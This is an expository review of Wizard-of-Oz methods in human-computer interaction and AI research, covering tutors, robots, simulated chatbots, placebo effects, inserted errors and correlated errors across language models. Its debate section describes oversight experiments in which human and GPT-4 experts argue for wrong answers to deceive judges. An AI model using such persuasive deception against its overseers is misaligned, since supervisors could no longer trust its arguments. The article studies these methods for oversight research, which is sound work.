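An ordinary tutoring program reacts only to wrong answers. A good human tutor also notices when a student gives the right answer in a doubtful voice, and explains the point anyway. The Pittsburgh group had built the wizarded tutor to test whether a program that did this would teach better.

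In 2007 a hidden person (the "wizard") marked each answer and judged whether the student sounded uncertain. A simple version of the program gave students who sounded uncertain the same extra explanation as students who had answered wrongly. A complex version varied the explanation according to whether the student was right and how certain they sounded. Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) reported in *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* that responding to uncertainty significantly improved learning. According to Drummond and Litman, only students with the simple version learned more than the others.

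The benefit also differed between men and women. In *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus* (2009), Forbes-Riley and Litman found that women learned best from one of the adaptive versions and that men learned no more from either. In *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (2014), they summarized the wizarded result as a gain only for women and from only one method of adapting.

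In 2008 the group ran the simple version with software in place of the wizard, to see whether the gain would hold. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of an Automatic User Disengagement Detector* (Forbes-Riley, Litman and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure. The 72 students read a short physics text, took a test, worked through five problems with the tutor and took an equivalent test. Their average score rose from 51 to 73 percent.

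Later papers, such as *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2012), say that adapting to uncertainty improved task success both with the wizard and with full automation. The pair's original report on the automated tutor was more guarded. *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* (2011) says that students with the adaptive tutor did better than two comparison groups, but that the difference was significant only for a subset.

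They traced the weaker result to the detector, which missed or misjudged many doubtful answers. Students therefore received fewer of the extra explanations than intended, and fewer than a wizard would have given. When the software correctly recognised uncertainty and responded to it, students' performance at that point improved significantly. Students who received more of the extra explanations also learned more overall, although this is only a correlation. So the teaching idea seems to have worked when the software applied it.

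The group's later experiments give a rough idea of how much of the benefit was lost. The researchers added a response to boredom and other signs of disengagement, such as a student singing the answer, and tested the combination with a wizard and then with software. They measured the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved. For example, a student who goes from 50 to 69 percent has gained 19 of a possible 50 points, or 38 percent.

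With the wizard, students who had both adaptations gained 58 percent on average, against 38 percent for students in the earlier wizarded experiment who had neither. With the software, the figures were 53 and 47 percent. The benefit fell from 20 points to about seven, which was not statistically significant. But each group had only about 20 students, so the standard error of the 13-point drop is about nine points. The wizarded comparison also combines two experiments run years apart. The results suggest, but do not establish, that automation weakened the effect.

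The pattern by gender looked different too. With the automated tutor, men learned significantly more when it responded to disengagement, and women did not. The wizarded finding concerned uncertainty, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the subgroups contained only seven to 16 students. The wizarded sessions would have given a designer little basis for deciding which students should get an adaptive tutor.

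### Robots with and without an operator

The wizard in the physics tutor only judged the answers. An operator who also does the talking replaces much more of the machine. *Analysis and Detection of Differences in Spoken User Behaviors* (Elmers, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) compared conversations with ERICA, a human-looking robot at Kyoto University, when it ran by itself and when a hidden operator spoke through it. ERICA acted as an attentive listener in some sessions, while people talked about food, travel or the pandemic, and conducted a practice job interview in others.

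In both settings, people behaved differently with the operator than with the machine, but the differences did not always go in the same direction. The researchers divided the speech into stretches between pauses and measured the length of each in Japanese characters.

| | Listening: robot alone | Listening: operator | Interview: robot alone | Interview: operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 109 | 44 | 29 |
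| Average length of a stretch of speech (characters) | 9.9 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| Stretches with fillers such as "um" | 27% | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| Stretches with signals of attention such as "mhm" | 11% | 12% | 10% | 17% |
| Stretches with laughter | 2.4% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

With the operator, people laughed more and gave more signs of attention in both settings. But they spoke in longer stretches and used more fillers when ERICA was listening, and spoke in shorter stretches with fewer fillers when it was interviewing. Elmers and colleagues suggest that the operator made the interview feel more real, so candidates tried harder to avoid saying "um". Because some effects of the operator depended on the setting, researchers could not use figures from wizarded small talk to correct the results of a wizarded interview.

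Almost all of these differences are statistically significant, but the tests make them look more certain than they are. Elmers and colleagues compared about 50,000 stretches of speech from only 282 sessions, and these stretches are not independent, because people who laugh once in a conversation tend to laugh again. The sessions also took place over several years, during which people's circumstances changed. The robot's speaker played the operator's real voice, while the autonomous ERICA had a synthetic one, so people may have laughed more because the operator's replies were better or because the voice was human.

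A Stockholm study shows how much depends on the wizard's equipment. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) had five wizards control a robot head during five-minute conversations about ethical dilemmas, such as whether robots should be judges. Each of 25 users talked to the robot three times, and the wizard used a different interface each time. With the most restricted one, the wizard watched a video, read an automatic transcript of the user's speech and chose from prepared sentences. The second added live sound. The third was a virtual-reality headset that passed the wizard's own voice and facial expressions to the robot.

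| Wizard's interface | Silence before the robot replied | Time the user spoke | Changes of speaker at which the robot interrupted | Perceived intelligence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, prepared sentences | 6.7 s | 93 s | 18% | 3.2 |
| Live sound, prepared sentences | 2.7 s | 106 s | 14% | 3.6 |
| Headset, wizard's own words | 2.3 s | 123 s | 6% | 4.0 |

The clearest comparison is between the two interfaces with prepared sentences. With both, the robot spoke prewritten lines in a synthetic voice, and the only difference for the wizard was whether they could hear the user live. The topic and the robot's face and voice also changed between conversations, but the researchers randomised their order. Hearing the user cut the silence by four seconds. Users then talked for 15 percent longer and rated the robot almost half a point more intelligent, although the same person was controlling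 it. A researcher who used only the transcript interface might have mistaken users' dislike of the wait for evidence that people find such robots dull.

The headset changed several things at once, including the voice, so nobody can say which of them won users over. It was also the version users most suspected. When asked afterwards whether a human might have controlled any of the systems, 42 percent of users named the headset version, and about half of those mentioned the voice. Suspicion may matter less than researchers fear, since *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and colleagues, 2022) found no significant difference in how 29 people rated a robot when it revealed its operator. Still, a wizard who is free enough to hold a fluent conversation is harder to pass off as a machine than one who follows a stiff script like Vero's.

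Miniota and colleagues' study had no autonomous robot, so it can't show which interface comes closest to one. But it means that a single comparison between "the wizard" and "the machine" partly measures the effect of the interface the operator used. ERICA's operators spoke freely into a microphone. If they had read a transcript and chosen from prepared sentences instead, the autonomous robot might have done better than they did.

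### People in place of an AI that needs supervision

Some researchers have used people as stand-ins for AI systems that were expected to become more capable than their human supervisors. They wanted to find out how users could check an adviser that knows more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides who is right. Its supporters hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so that honest arguments win.

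In 2019 no AI system could hold such a debate in ordinary language. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed having people play the debaters in the meantime, to test whether people make good judges. They called this a variant of the Wizard-of-Oz technique in which the judges would know the debaters were human. A good experiment would need questions with known answers, wrong answers that sounded plausible, and debaters who knew more than the judge. The debaters would also need to be skilled, because an honest debater might beat a clumsy liar but lose to a practised one.

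They tried the idea informally with a game. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles the debaters drew to support their arguments and, at the end, one pixel that each of them chose. The honest debater usually won. But Irving and Askell noticed that a judge could spoil the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest debater could read them off the picture, while a human liar had to invent them quickly.

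People can give themselves away when they lie, but a machine might not. Irving and Askell called these clues "tells", and listed tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to construct a lie. If judges in an all-human experiment relied on tells, debate would look safer than it is, because the honest side would be winning for reasons that don't apply to an AI. Irving and Askell also doubted whether experts in a subject would make good stand-ins, since most experts have practice only in telling the truth.

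*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment of this kind at New York University. The 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 members of the university's debate team. Debaters read a science-fiction story of several thousand words and argued in writing for two different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. Because lying took longer, the judge saw the two sides' speeches only when both were finished, so that timing would not reveal who was lying.

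Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50 percent chance of defending the wrong answer. By then language models could argue in ordinary prose, so the researchers ran both formats again with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. The judges were human in both runs.

| Share of judgments that were correct | Human experts | GPT-4 |
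|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% |
| Consultancy, expert defends the right answer | about 88% | 74% |
| Consultancy, expert defends the wrong answer | 60% | 87% |

The 88 percent is an estimate. It follows from the other human figures if the consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often.

Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human experts, a significant difference, but they detected no difference with GPT-4. If they had run only the human version, a reader might have recommended debate for the models of the time, where it would have made no measurable improvement.

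The two lower rows show why. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges did better when it was lying than when it was telling the truth. Judges could tell which answer it had been told to defend by catching it in a poor lie or getting it to produce good arguments for the other side. When it was honest, they never got such a clear signal and remained in doubt. So the human stand-ins were misleading even about whether judges do better with an honest adviser or a dishonest one.

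GPT-4 was a weak debater in other ways. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human experts did, and it often repeated quotations. In debates, 35 percent of its quoted material was redundant, compared with 3 percent for the humans. Michael and colleagues note that developers had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, which may have made it particularly bad at lying.

Michael and colleagues used people to stand in for the stronger systems they expected later, not for GPT-4. They interpreted the results as a trend in which debate becomes more reliable and consultancy less reliable as the experts become more skilled, from GPT-4 to trained human debaters. An analysis of the judges' mistakes gives this some support. In 46 percent of the wrong judgments in human debates, the honest side had failed to use important evidence that a better debater would have used. In 52 percent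 of the wrong judgments in consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which would be even harder with a better liar.

But the trend has only two points, and people and GPT-4 differ in much more than skill. Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy in June 2023 and the AI debaters in July, after some judges had practised for months. The group of participants changed during that time, and practice could have raised the scores in the GPT-4 sessions. They partly corrected for this but did not assign the conditions at random from the beginning.

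These experiments are now of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old. The practical reason for using human debaters is also gone because, as a commentary from ESSEC Metalab points out, language models let researchers run the version with two AI debaters and a human judge, which was not feasible in 2019. For present systems, the judges' accuracy with live debaters is a better guide than either column of the table.

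### Which way the gap runs

In both Pittsburgh and New York, the people outperformed the software of the day. The wizard marked answers more accurately than the speech recogniser, and the student debaters lied better than GPT-4. Readers of older Wizard-of-Oz studies of this kind can therefore roughly correct for the difference by assuming that the real system would have done somewhat worse. With current language models, that correction may be right for only some properties.

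Speed is the clearest case. Even the fastest wizards in Stockholm took more than two seconds to reply, and those who worked from a transcript took nearly seven. A wizard who has to type can't keep up with speech, while a language model can write a long paragraph in a few seconds. If people find a slow robot less intelligent, as the Stockholm ratings suggest, a study with a typing wizard will probably underestimate how intelligent they find a live chatbot. A study will probably also underestimate this if the wizard is less fluent than the chatbot because he or she has to pick from a few dozen prepared sentences.

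The wizard may still be better than a machine at judging what another person means. The automated tutor failed mainly because it missed the doubt in students' voices, which a human listener catches more often, though not always. Current speech systems recognise words much better than those of 2008, so users probably have less reason to speak slowly and drop their pronouns, but better word recognition doesn't show that the systems also detect hesitation. A single wizard study can therefore understate how quick and fluent a live model is while overstating how well it interprets the user, and the net effect on trust or learning could be in either direction.

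The debate figures need a similar adjustment. Judges advised by dishonest human consultants decided wrongly 40 percent of the time, and that figure underestimates the danger if a current model can argue for a wrong answer better than a university debater. A format that protects judges because people are slow to invent details, as in the game with the photograph, might offer no protection against a model that invents them quickly.

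Thomason and Litman suggested narrowing the gap by having wizards make deliberate mistakes until users treated them like the less accurate software. That works when the person is better than the machine. When the machine is faster, researchers have to adjust the machine instead, for example by delaying a live model's replies to match a wizard's. They could then assign participants at random to the wizard, the delayed model or the model at full speed. Comparing the two versions of the model would show the effect of speed, and comparing the wizard with the delayed model would show what differences remain when speed is equal.

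## What participants believe they are dealing with

In the physics tutor comparison, students believed they were talking to software in both versions, so their beliefs could not explain the differences. Most simulations depend on participants believing this. Participants who suspect that a person is typing may be reacting to a person, so their results are weak evidence about machines. But believing that the system is an AI can also change what participants expect and how they rate it, whatever it does.

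### Checking for suspicion

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, hired five customer-support workers to pose as a travel-booking chatbot. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chatted with it to choose two flights and a hotel. The researchers then asked participants how they thought the system worked technically, because asking directly whether it was human might have planted the idea. Two coders read the answers and identified the same 13 people as having suspected a person, usually because a worker had made a typo or taken too long to reply.

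Khadpe and colleagues excluded all 13 suspicious participants and reported the rate of suspicion as 10.4 percent, which is 13 out of 125, the minimum sample size they had calculated. Since 140 participants remained after the exclusions, the actual rate was probably 13 out of 153, or 8.5 percent.

Other researchers have found much more doubt. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 179 people chatted with a wizard posing as a customer-service chatbot. Only 44 percent said they had not known it was a human. Another 30 percent had been slightly suspicious, 21 percent strongly suspicious and 5 percent certain. The people in the last two groups mentioned emojis, personal or empathetic replies and answers that did not fit the question. A few said the wizard had told them by accident.

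The questions may explain part of the gap between these studies. Questions with graded answers pick up mild doubts that people would not mention when explaining how the software works, but they may also prompt people to remember doubts they never had. *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (Barger, 2025) therefore combined several measures. Each of 52 graduate students had an hour with a professional coach, and for half of them an animated avatar and voice-changing software disguised the coach as an AI. Barger first asked an open question about who they had talked to, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and finally had them rate their belief that the coach was an AI and their belief that it was a human. On the combined index, which runs from 3 to 18, belief in an AI averaged 14.2 with the disguised coaches and 5.1 with the others. The disguise clearly worked on average, but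 a few people may still have seen through it.

### What excluding the suspicious does

Excluding people who saw through the deception can create a difference between groups that random assignment had made alike. Khadpe and colleagues told some participants that the bot was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others that it was modelled on a trained professional or a shrewd executive. The wizards did not know which description a participant had read. Someone who expects a toddler and meets a competent travel agent may be quicker to suspect a person, so exclusion could remove more people from that group.

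In a hypothetical study, 100 people are told that a bot is like a toddler, and another 100 that the same bot is like a professional. Whichever description they get, 80 people in each group rate the bot 4 out of 5 and 20 sceptics rate it 2, so both groups average 3.6. All 20 sceptics in the toddler group voice suspicion, but only five in the professional group do. Excluding those who voice suspicion raises the averages to 4.0 and 3.7. The toddler description then appears to make people like the bot more, although it only made more of them voice suspicion.

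In the actual experiment, too few participants were excluded to produce the main result. The 56 people who had read one of the unflattering descriptions were more willing to go on using the bot than the 56 they were compared with, averaging 4.25 out of 5 against 3.42. Even if all 13 excluded participants had read an unflattering description and given the lowest possible score, that group's average would still have been 3.64. If a quarter of the participants had been suspicious, as in the customer-service study, excluding them could easily have changed the result.

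If typos and slow replies make participants suspect a human wizard, excluding those participants also leaves only the sessions in which the wizard typed quickly and accurately. The results then describe a better chatbot than the average participant used. Researchers can guard against both problems by reporting how many people they excluded from each group and giving the results with and without them.

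### Reactions to a partner that people think is a machine

How much a failed deception matters depends on what researchers are measuring. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, found 162 studies that compared people's reactions to a human partner and to an "agent" such as a chatbot or robot, and pooled 146 of them. The two partners had to play the same role and perform equally well. In one study, for example, a robot and a person gave the same scripted feedback on a speech. The table shows some of the 23 responses they analysed, with differences measured in standard deviations. A negative number means the response was weaker towards the agent.

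| Response | Agent minus human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the partner as acting intentionally | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Generous or helpful behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
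| Sense of a real social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
| Trust, by questionnaire | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust, by behaviour (including reliance) | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Participant's own task performance | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |

A few participants who suspect that a human is controlling the system would probably not distort an average measure of reliance much, because people rely on human and artificial partners about equally when both perform equally well. In a study of generosity or guilt, however, these participants would make people look kinder to machines than they are. These comparisons of human and artificial partners are averages over studies that often disagree, particularly about whether people see the partner as acting intentionally and how likeable they find it. Belief alone does not explain all the gaps, because the agents and humans could also look and sound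 different, and the gaps in likeability and competence were no longer significant in studies where they looked alike.

Some of the agents ran by themselves and others were operated by wizards, but this made no difference to how people rated qualities such as rapport and empathy. In real-time interactions, neither kind of agent scored significantly below the human partner. Agents did worse only when participants read a description and imagined the interaction. This is encouraging for researchers who use wizards, but the comparison is across different studies, and Zhou and colleagues had included only agents that performed as well as a person. A wizard may stand in well for that kind of machine but poorly for one that is much faster or makes stranger mistakes.

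Barger's coaching experiment fits the general pattern. Students rated their working relationship with the coach at 74.5 out of 84 when they saw a human and at 72.7 when they saw a supposed AI, a difference that was not significant. But Barger had calculated that detecting even a medium-sized difference would take 102 people, twice as many as took part. The results are compatible with anything from a 3-point advantage for the AI to a 7-point advantage for the human. One student, whose supposed AI was really a professional coach, reported feeling freer to discuss sensitive topics because an AI would not be so judgmental.

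### Help that was never there

A placebo effect is a benefit that comes from expecting a treatment to work, as when a sugar pill relieves pain. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a description of an AI could have the same effect. Participants unscrambled letters to form words. Some read that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty to their stress level, but there was no AI and the difficulty never adapted.

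In the first experiment, which compared separate groups, the story about a webcam AI did not significantly raise expectations. A simpler story, that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes, did raise them, and people who read it also rated their own performance higher afterwards. Neither story changed how many puzzles people solved. In the second experiment, 75 people solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it. They solved 61.2 percent with it and 60.8 percent without it, but afterwards they still believed they had done better with the AI.

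Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, looked for an effect on performance in a faster task. A letter flashed for a twentieth of a second, and participants had to say which of two letters it was. They wore electrodes on their fingers, supposedly so that an AI could adapt the pace to their stress. Half of the 64 participants read that the system was reliable and improved performance, and the other half read that it was risky and made performance worse. Both groups expected to do better with it. In a follow-up with 90 people online, even those who had to prove they had understood the negative description expected to be faster with the AI, though they no longer expected more correct answers.

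When the AI was supposedly on, participants responded in 604 milliseconds on average and got 90.1 percent of the letters right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4 percent when it was off. Kloft and colleagues treat this as a real effect on behaviour, but that is doubtful. Their main analysis used more than 22,000 responses from only 58 people and did not allow the effect to vary between people. Counting each person once, the difference in speed is only 0.12 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce in a group of that size. Practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster between the first and second halves.

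After revealing the trick, the researchers asked participants whether they had believed in the AI. Twenty-seven said yes, twenty-seven said partly and ten said no. The difference in speed did not depend on their answers. Perhaps a notice on the screen that the AI is active affects even people who doubt it, or perhaps people cannot accurately report what they believed once they know the truth.

The evidence for placebo effects is much stronger for expectations than for performance, with the evidence for self-ratings in between. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected more of a computer mouse when its label promised AI support, but they didn't point better with it or think that they had. Familiarity with mice may have kept their judgments realistic.

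Kosch and colleagues recommend testing a new system against a sham version described to participants in the same words. If people rate both equally highly, the high ratings come from the description. A wizard differs from a sham because the wizard does help, but a study comparing a wizard with a live model still has to describe both in the same way, or the comparison will include a placebo effect.

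### A simulated physician with bad news

Participants are harder to convince when the situation is frightening and they know it is invented. In *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026) had 163 healthy volunteers play patients who learn that they have the gene for Huntington's disease, a severe brain disorder. Either a researcher playing a physician broke the news in person or by video, or a wizard posing as an AI broke it through a text chatbot or a talking avatar. All four versions followed the same script, and the volunteers knew that nobody had really tested them.

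Volunteers who talked to a human reported more stress than those who talked to the supposed AI (63.5 against 52.1 points), and their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, fell more slowly. The calmer volunteers did not remember more of the consultation. On multiple-choice questions about it, chatbot users got 86 percent right, avatar users 94 percent, and those who talked to the human on video 96 percent.

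The volunteers also rated how credible the situation was, with averages of 48 for the human in person, 45 for both the human on video and the chatbot, and 32 for the avatar. All four averages were below the midpoint of the scale, and the differences between them were not significant. Since even the situations with a visible human were rated below the midpoint, the volunteers probably doubted the invented diagnosis as well as the AI.

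People who found the situation more credible reported more stress, so the avatar may have been less stressful partly because it was less convincing. Its users reported about 10 points less stress than people who met the physician in person. The avatar's lower credibility could account for 3 to 8 of those points, depending on which group's data are used to estimate how stress varies with credibility. Low credibility does not explain why the chatbot was no more stressful than the avatar, because people found the chatbot about as credible as the human on video. But chatbot users read the news while the others heard it, and Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a supposed AI from that of the medium.

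### The dispute over deception

Experimental economists would reject many of these studies because the researchers lied to participants. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes the norm in economics that researchers who tell participants something false should not expect to publish. One reason is that people who suspect a trick behave differently. Another is that people who learn that one AI was fake may distrust the next experiment, even if that experiment involves no deception. Many studies recruit from the same websites, where some people take part in experiments all day.

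Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction commonly accept deception if an ethics committee approves it and participants are debriefed, meaning they are told the truth afterwards. Barger arranged for counsellors to be available and sent participants a letter explaining why the deception had been necessary. Mayer and colleagues argue that a simulation let them study reactions to bad news without exposing patients to an untested way of delivering it. Debriefing is fairer to participants, but it also teaches them that the AI in an experiment may be fake, so it doesn't resolve the objection about later studies. How much harm this does is unknown. Collins raises the possibility but doesn't measure it.

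Participants can be deceived even when a study uses a real model. In an experiment that Collins criticises, researchers told participants that a model was 85 percent accurate, although it was right on only 66.5 percent of the test cases. The researchers wanted to study people who rely too much on an AI's advice, but participants who had heard the higher figure had a good reason to follow the advice, so their behaviour is poor evidence of a bias.

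Some researchers avoid outright lies by choosing their words carefully. Logg, Minson and Moore told participants that an "algorithm" had estimated a person's weight from a photograph, when the estimate was an average of other people's guesses. Collins considers this technically true but misleading. Replaying a real model's output is more honest, since researchers can truthfully say that a model produced the advice and still control which advice people see. For studies of conversation, using a live model is now usually the simplest way to avoid lying.

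### Expectations after ChatGPT

Although the physician study appeared in 2026, Mayer and colleagues collected its data between May and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. They think their volunteers probably had lower or vaguer expectations of an AI than people have today. Barger ran the coaching sessions between March and June 2023 and suspects the excitement about AI at the time made the disguised coaches more believable.

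Regular users now know how a chatbot writes and how quickly it answers. In the customer-service study, some participants became suspicious because the wizard was more impulsive or less formal than the chatbots they were used to. The typos and slow replies that gave wizards away in 2020 are probably even stronger clues today. Vero's canned phrases helped people believe it was an AI in 2022, but they might now seem odd for one. Researchers therefore can't assume from an old suspicion rate that a similar deception would still work.

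The broader finding that expectations affect people's judgments seems more durable. The mouse experiment shows that an AI label can still raise expectations, and *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect expectations more than performance. But people's default expectations have probably changed, and some older results depend on them. Khadpe and colleagues argued that their unflattering descriptions succeeded because people liked a bot that did better than they had expected. A wizard who can only look up hotels and flights may no longer do better than people expect.

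Zhou and colleagues ended their search in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. They expect that people who use language models every day may come to see machines as more competent and likeable. But they doubt that people will become as generous towards machines as towards one another, because generosity may depend on what people think a machine is rather than on how well it performs. If they are right, the older figures on perceived competence will go out of date sooner than those on generosity and guilt.

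## Errors that researchers insert and errors that models make

Even participants who are fully convinced that they are using an AI may get a false picture of its failures, because researchers have to invent the failures in a simulation. Many researchers don't invent any. *Wizard of Errors* (Jansen and Colombo, 2022) cites a review of Wizard-of-Oz studies with robots, only 3.7 percent of which included deliberate errors. Studies without errors can't measure overreliance, because participants never see wrong advice.

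The simplest way to insert errors is to flip a preset share of the correct verdicts at random, as in the hotel-review example. This lets researchers set the exact error rate, but the errors are unrelated to anything in the reviews. If the AI writes prose, there is no verdict to flip, so researchers write mistakes by hand, such as an explanation that quotes a sentence the review doesn't contain.

Researchers who write errors for a simulated system can use a list of known failure types to avoid writing the same kind of mistake every time. The list in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) includes answers that contradict their source, unsupported additions, misread instructions, sudden changes of topic and popular misconceptions. Researchers still have to find out how often a given model makes each kind of mistake, and on which questions.

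### The Wizard of Errors

Jansen and Colombo built a web tool that combines a list of failure types with a human wizard. It simulates systems that put a label on what they see, such as image recognition, and works as follows:

1. Before the study, the designer fills in a table, the error repository, with four wrong responses for every right one. If the right answer is flour, a similarity error is something related, such as oats, and a wild error is something unrelated, such as maple syrup. A segmentation error comes from looking at the wrong part of the picture, for example at salt in the background. In a no-recognition error, the system gives no answer.
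2. The designer sets a target accuracy, such as 70 percent.
3. During the session, the wizard watches what the participant does and enters the right answer.
4. The wizard chooses a confidence score and sends either the right answer or one of the four errors.
5. The tool shows the accuracy so far, and the wizard makes more or fewer errors to reach the target.

Ten design students who had used machine learning in a project tested the tool. They played the wizard for a smart kitchen counter while watching a video of someone adding 12 ingredients to bowls. They averaged 59 percent when the target was 50 percent, and 69 percent when it was 70. They could roughly control the error rate, although they hesitated to make errors at first.

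The students had more trouble imitating the kinds of errors a machine makes. They mostly chose similarity errors and hardly any wild ones, because sending an absurd answer felt unnatural. They misidentified coconut oil 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for the other ingredients, and one student said the reason was that they had never used it. The students also gave higher confidence scores to right answers, whereas a real model can be just as confident when it is wrong.

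Jansen and Colombo conclude that wizards can't set aside their human reasoning. But their study had no trained model of the kitchen to compare the students with, and a real classifier's confidence also tends to be higher when it is right. The test shows that wizards make errors that seem logical to people, but not how much these differ from a particular model's errors.

As a remedy, they suggest that the designer decide in advance how many errors of each type to include and let the tool assign them at random. The wizard would then only have to identify the ingredient. This would control how many errors of each type occur, but it would scatter them across the ingredients. A real system might fail on coconut oil every time, or on eggs only after somebody has cracked them.

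### Different models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen between the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

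More recent models show the same tendency. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

These figures describe which mistake models make when they are wrong. If there are only two possible answers, only one can be wrong, so it matters more whether models are wrong on the same cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this for models that judged which of two texts was better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between frontier models (the most capable ones) from different companies, but only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

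*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all got the same questions wrong about 3 percent of the time, far more often than expected from the correlations between pairs of models. This estimate is based on only 22 questions in two tests, so the exact size of the discrepancy is uncertain.

Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. If *n* estimates have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth as much as this number of independent estimates:

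*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty such estimates are worth 30 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.65 independent ones.

Whether an error came from the researchers or from a model matters in any experiment where participants can check the AI's advice elsewhere. A second chatbot will probably contradict a mistake the researchers wrote, but it may well repeat one that a real model made. Asking the real model again may not expose the mistake either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives an equivalent wrong answer in all of 15 further attempts. In a simulated system, by contrast, the wizard (the person playing the AI) might retract an inserted error when the participant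 questions it.

Faulty tests probably account for some of the agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that models sometimes agreed because the question was flawed. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will give the same correct answer and the test will count it as a shared error. This could explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues found among more accurate models.

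People's errors also correlate, but perhaps less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human figures come from earlier research on different questions. The correlations are hard to compare because an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction, and one set of questions may include more such events than another.

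### Whether models fail where people fail

For reliance, the overlap between the AI's errors and the user's matters more than the overlap between different models' errors, but there is less evidence on the overlap with users. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared errors on 56 tasks and found that people and language models made similar kinds of mistakes. But the comparison included only tasks on which both had made at least one error, so it can't show how often their errors coincide.

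If models often err on the same things people find hard, the design students' trouble with coconut oil may be more realistic than it looks. A wizard who errs on what they find hard will make errors that overlap with other people's, which random flips would not. How much overlap is realistic depends on the model.

Researchers can measure how much a model's errors overlap with people's errors on the task they are studying. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) describes a simple check of whether a model's wrong answer is the one that most students chose. Most of the reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed already recorded people's unaided answers, so those researchers would only need to run a real model on the same cases.

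### Whether users can learn where an AI fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a simulated AI called Marvin to study how easily users learn to expect an AI's regular errors. Online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, they could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a button that computed the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for pressing the button. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right.

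The researchers randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves. To earn money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on every small circle. One worker first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and after about 45 rounds began to overrule it on small circles of any colour.

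Workers scored higher when Marvin's failures followed one rule than when they followed two (for example, failing on objects that were either red and square or small and circular). They generally scored lower when the objects had more features. They also learned more easily when Marvin always failed in the same situation than when it only usually did.

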